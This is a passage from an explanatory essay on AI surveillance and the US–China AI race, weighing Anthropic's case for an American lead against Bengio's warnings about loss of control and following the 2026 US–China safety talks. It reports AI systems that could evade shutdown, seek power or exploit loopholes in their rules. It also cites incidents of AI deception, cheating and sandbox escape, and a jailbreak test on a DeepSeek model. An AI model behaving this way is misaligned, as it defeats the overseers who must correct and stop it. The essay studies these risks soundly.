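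Some companies now say their systems can detect more than a person's identity. Feldstein reported in 2022 that Huawei and Dahua had worked with the Chinese government on trials of software meant to recognise emotions, and of software that picks out Uyghurs by their faces. Zhang (2026) reports in *The Chinese AI police tech aimed at physical, psychological and emotional states* that firms at a police equipment fair in Beijing in June 2026 showed cameras that they said could measure a suspect's vital signs and even "core motivation". Measuring a pulse on camera is plausible, but the claim about motives is a sales pitch and deserves considerable suspicion. In *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, wearing the wrong expression is an offence called "facecrime". A camera that can't read motives could still get people into trouble for their expressions if the police trusted its results.

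## How the warning fits the later US–China argument over AI

Since Bengio's interview, the idea that the United States is in an AI race with China has become common in Washington, and some who hold it cite Chinese surveillance as a reason to win. Bengio shares their fear of what an authoritarian government could do with AI, but he opposes racing because he now thinks it could leave nobody in control of the technology.

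### The case for staying ahead

Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, sets out the case most fully in its policy paper *2028* (2026). The paper starts from the claim that authoritarian governments already use AI to repress people and will do it better as AI improves. Anthropic argues that such governments have until now needed people to do the watching and punishing, which limited how far they could go, and that powerful AI may remove that limit.

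This is the problem of finding enough people to watch Orwell's telescreens. The argument is convincing as a forecast but goes a little too far as a description of the present. Anthropic says that face recognition, biometric data and the monitoring of communications allowed repression in Xinjiang on a scale that humans alone could not achieve, but much of that repression relied on visiting officials and simple rules.

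The next premise is that whoever builds the most advanced AI will shape the rules and norms for using it. Anthropic wants elected governments to have that influence, and adds that Chinese laboratories are less careful about safety. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety test results by 2025. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek obeyed 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to bypass its safeguards, compared with 8% for American models.

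The next claim in the argument is that the United States will lose its lead unless it acts. In May 2026 Anthropic estimated that American models were at least several months ahead, mainly because American companies have far more of the advanced chips used to train and run AI. It cites an estimate that the Chinese company Huawei will produce only 4% as much computing power as the American chipmaker Nvidia in 2026. Chinese labs make up some of the difference with smuggled chips and rented data centres abroad. They also use "distillation attacks", in which they open thousands of fraudulent accounts, collect an American model's answers and use them to imitate it. Anthropic thinks that stopping these practices could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months.

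Anthropic therefore says that democracies must stay ahead, and it recommends stricter export controls on chips, action against distillation and more exports of American AI. It argues that a close contest would harm safety, because companies would rush out new models and governments would be afraid to regulate them. It doesn't say that democracies should skip safety work to go faster. It expects safety talks with China to go best when the United States has a large lead. It also has doubts about the word "race", which suggests a finish line where one side wins for good.

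The weakest step in the argument is the claim that having the best models would help a country shape how other governments use theirs. The police in Xinjiang didn't need the world's best AI, and it's hard to see how a better American model would restrain them. Even in Anthropic's hopeful scenario, China matches the American models of 2028 in 2029 or 2030, so the Chinese police would get better tools a year or two later. Anthropic hopes that democracies would use that time to set norms, but China has so far had little trouble ignoring democratic norms about surveillance.

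The case for a lead in AI is much stronger for hacking than for surveillance, because a lead is worth much more where the first country to use a technology can close off an opportunity for the second. Anthropic gives the example of its own model, Mythos Preview, which can find flaws in software and combine them into an attack. With its help, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. A rival who gets an equally good model a year later can't exploit the flaws they have already fixed.

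It is also unclear whether a lead would make AI labs more cautious. In the hopeful scenario, the few labs far ahead of everyone else are all American, but they would still be competing with one another, and none of Anthropic's three recommendations would require them to spend the extra time on safety. Anthropic would also benefit commercially from weaker Chinese competitors, which is a reason to ask for good evidence, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

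### How companies promoted the race

American fears of losing to China in AI date from 2017, when the Chinese government published a plan to become a world leader in the field by 2030. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, describes how companies used those fears. In 2018, a year before Bengio asked for strict regulation of face tracking, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, was already using China as an argument against it. He told the US Senate that restricting innovation in areas such as face recognition would mean "we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors".

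Others used the argument to ask for money or to oppose other rules. According to a New Yorker report that Transformer cites, Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project", and that OpenAI needed billions in government funding to keep up. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do any intellectual task as well as a human expert.) One official later decided the story was just a sales pitch. In 2024 a website paid for by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned Californians that a bill requiring safety tests for powerful models would "let China take the lead on AI".

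People have also cited the race to justify opposite policies. The Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips in October 2022, and some of its officials came to believe that the first country to reach AGI would dominate permanently. Several of Donald Trump's advisers doubt that AGI is close, and David Sacks, then his AI adviser, defined winning as having the world run on American technology. Nvidia, which sells the chips, calls export controls "misguided" for much the same reason. If withholding chips from China and selling them there both count as ways to win, a government needs some other reason to choose between them.

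Transformer's evidence about China matters more than the companies' motives, which can't show whether the race is real. The country's main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, focuses on spreading AI through the economy and doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. In the five-year plan published in March 2026, China says only that it will "explore development paths" for general AI. The government has not pooled the country's computing power, as it would need to for a serious attempt at AGI.

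This is good evidence against a Chinese Manhattan Project, but China may be spending less on AGI partly because American controls leave it little choice. The heads of several Chinese AI companies say they want AGI, and executives have told interviewers that they are short of chips. The evidence also doesn't refute Anthropic's first premise, because a government that wants AI used as widely as electricity may well want it in every police station.

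Transformer discloses that its main funder, Coefficient Giving, also supported two research organisations that helped shape the Biden policy. This is little reason to distrust the article, since it criticises that policy.

There is no evidence that Bengio's "1984" remark influenced American policy. Neither Anthropic nor Transformer mentions him or the remark, and the fears it expressed were circulating in Washington before he spoke to Bloomberg.

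### "We all lose"

Bengio himself addressed the US–China AI race after 2023, by which time he had become much more worried about AI in general. In March 2023 he signed an open letter about advanced AI from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit. In September he published *AI and Catastrophic Risk*, an essay about the dangers of superhuman AI to democracy, human rights and human existence. In a passage the Journal of Democracy quoted, he warned that a few people who controlled such systems would have "a level of power never before seen in human history".

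His fullest reply to the argument for racing is in the "US-China cold war" passage of a July 2024 essay (Bengio, in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*). He accepts much of the argument. He thinks democratic institutions protect human rights much better than autocratic ones, and he says autocratic governments are "already using" AI to control dissent, including through face recognition. In 2018 he had told Ford only that China was "potentially" doing this. He now also fears that AGI could keep autocrats in power, and even bring about an autocratic world government. But he points out that the Chinese fear American AI too, which drives their government to go faster, and he calls the situation "a tragic dilemma".

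Unlike those who want to race, Bengio thinks the US and China could both lose to the technology itself. By loss of control he means that people could no longer correct or stop an AI system that pursued goals of its own. He says this might happen without anybody intending it. Engineers design how a system learns, not its behaviour, so they can't easily inspect what it has learned. If they give it a goal and a safety rule in ordinary language, and it can't easily achieve the goal within the rule, it will tend to search for an interpretation that satisfies the wording but not the intention, as clever lawyers do with tax law. Avoiding being switched off and gaining more power are useful steps towards many goals, so a very capable system might take them even if its stated goal was harmless.

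Bengio says a system like that "would not respect any border" and that the politics of the country that built it would no longer matter: "We all lose." In an essay for the Aspen Strategy Group that October, he called the contest "a race where everyone could lose". He thinks governments can afford to fund both capability and safety research, and he doesn't ask the West to give up AI and leave the field to China. He also thinks the two countries could work together on safety research that doesn't make AI more powerful.

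His argument can hold even if disaster is unlikely. He cites a December 2023 survey in which the median AI researcher gave a 5% chance of AI causing harm on the scale of human extinction, and most people would accept some delay for a risk that size. But the argument depends on the delay making things safer, and if one country slows down alone, the other may build the dangerous system instead. Both countries would be better off if both were careful, but even with a shared danger, each may race because it expects the other to. Bengio sees this difficulty and worries that governments will find it easier to imagine a rival's supremacy than a machine out of control.

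The remaining option is a treaty, and Bengio's own case is weakest here. He says a treaty needs a common interest and a way to check compliance, and he admits that checking is hard because software is easy to change and hide. He discusses building advanced chips that can't be concealed and will run only code approved by an authority chosen jointly by the parties. Very few companies can make such chips, which gives governments leverage. The plan would fail if somebody found a much cheaper way to train AI, or if a finished model were stolen, since running a model takes far less computing power than training it.

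Anthropic wants to use the same bottleneck to keep advanced chips out of China. This conflicts with Bengio's plan, because a treaty of this kind works only if China uses the controlled chips, and a country that can't buy them has a strong reason to develop its own. Anthropic thinks China is making little progress in developing them. If Anthropic is right, there is still time to try Bengio's approach, but each new restriction probably makes China less willing to depend on foreign hardware.

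### What changed after 2019

Bengio's views changed most on the danger from AI itself. In 2018 he dismissed superintelligence as science fiction and complained that it distracted people from more urgent problems. By 2024 others were making the same complaint about his warnings. He replied that a democracy can discuss several dangers at once, much as talking about climate change doesn't stop anyone from talking about child labour. He attributes his change of view to ChatGPT, whose abilities he and most other AI researchers had expected to be decades away.

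He had also become less sure about openness. He was glad to share research with a Chinese company in 2019, but in 2024 he asked whether freely shared knowledge is always good for the world. He called the question painful and compared releasing an AGI's code to publishing the DNA sequence of a deadly virus.

Bengio's view of power hardly changed after the Bloomberg interview. In 2024 he wanted to make sure that "no single human, no single corporation and no single government" could abuse AGI. His remedies were still strict regulation and international treaties, as in 2019. He differs from Anthropic on this even where they agree about China. In the outcome Anthropic considers good, a few American companies are far ahead of the rest of the world, and Bengio would see that as a dangerous concentration of power too. He suggests forcing such companies to give board seats to independent scientists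 and representatives of the public.

In 2025 Bengio looked for an arrangement between an American victory and a treaty that includes every country. In October he called for a coalition of democracies, which sounds closer to Anthropic's position than his reluctance in 2019 to set countries against each other. A blueprint for multinational AI development followed in November. It put the United States' share of computing capacity at about 75%, China's at 15% and the European Union's at 5%, which leaves about 10% for all countries other than the United States and China. A coalition of those countries could do useful research, but it would struggle to keep up with the two leaders unless one of them joined.

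That December, Bengio (2025) named three new kinds of catastrophic risk in *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk*: chaos caused by weak groups with powerful tools, the concentration of power among strong groups, and loss of control. He wanted the world to manage advanced AI as a global public good, something that benefits everyone and that no country can look after alone. State surveillance of citizens is one case of the second risk.

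His warnings in 2026 were mostly about loss of control and the companies building AI. Before the launch of that year's International AI Safety Report, which he chairs, he said that some concerns had been "only theoretical until this year". Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026) gives deception and cheating by AI models as examples. In October he and 224 other specialists asked for immediate changes to how companies develop and release AI. Their letter described incidents in which AI had escaped its isolated environment and put outside organisations at risk, according to *Padre de la IA y otros 224 científicos piden “cambios inmediatos”* (2026) in the Peruvian newspaper El Comercio. Scott (2026), in *We need all hands on deck to head off AI risks*, mentions another open letter, in which Bengio asked employees of the leading AI companies to consider leaving.

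### The talks between Washington and Beijing

The US and Chinese governments have begun to discuss AI safety, as both Bengio and Anthropic wanted. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, they agreed to new talks. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, Chow (2026) quotes former American officials who thought Washington would learn about China's progress and weaknesses from the talks.

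On 20 September the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, met Chinese officials in Manhattan and proposed that each country alert the other to serious AI incidents. The talks left out chip export controls, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). The proposal was surprising from Bessent, who had written that spring that the real threat to AI safety was letting any country but the United States set the global standard.

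Later that month Trump and Xi Jinping, China's president, agreed to set up a regular dialogue and a channel for the alerts. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House said the leaders had chosen the term "super intelligence" over "artificial intelligence". But China's foreign ministry called the forum the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

Much of the plan was still vague in mid-November. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that neither government had said who would staff the channel, which incidents would count or how the other side should respond to an alert. Without shared rules, one country could mistake the other's technical failure for an attack. The next exchange was due that month, but as of 17 November it had no date of its own.

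Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen two days later. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump spoke against global regulation of AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep the technology under human control. Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). The agreement falls far short of a treaty, but it is closer to what Bengio said about killer robots in 2018 and 2019 than anything the two governments had offered on surveillance.

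The talks began while the United States was ahead, as Anthropic could point out, but nobody can tell from one case whether a larger lead would have helped or a smaller one would have hurt. Talks can survive export controls for a time, since these continued that autumn even though Washington tightened its limits on AI chips around the Shenzhen meeting. Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) thought the new limits would test the improved relations. Bengio was right that rivals can find a common interest in avoiding an accident. But an alert channel relies on each government to report its own failures, so it provides none of the checking that he says a treaty needs.

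None of the topics Bessent listed for the dialogue concerns the surveillance of citizens. China would be unlikely to discuss it, and the United States has more urgent things to ask for. Xi endorsed keeping AI under human control, but that would not prevent surveillance either, because a Big Brother state needs machines that do exactly what the government tells them.
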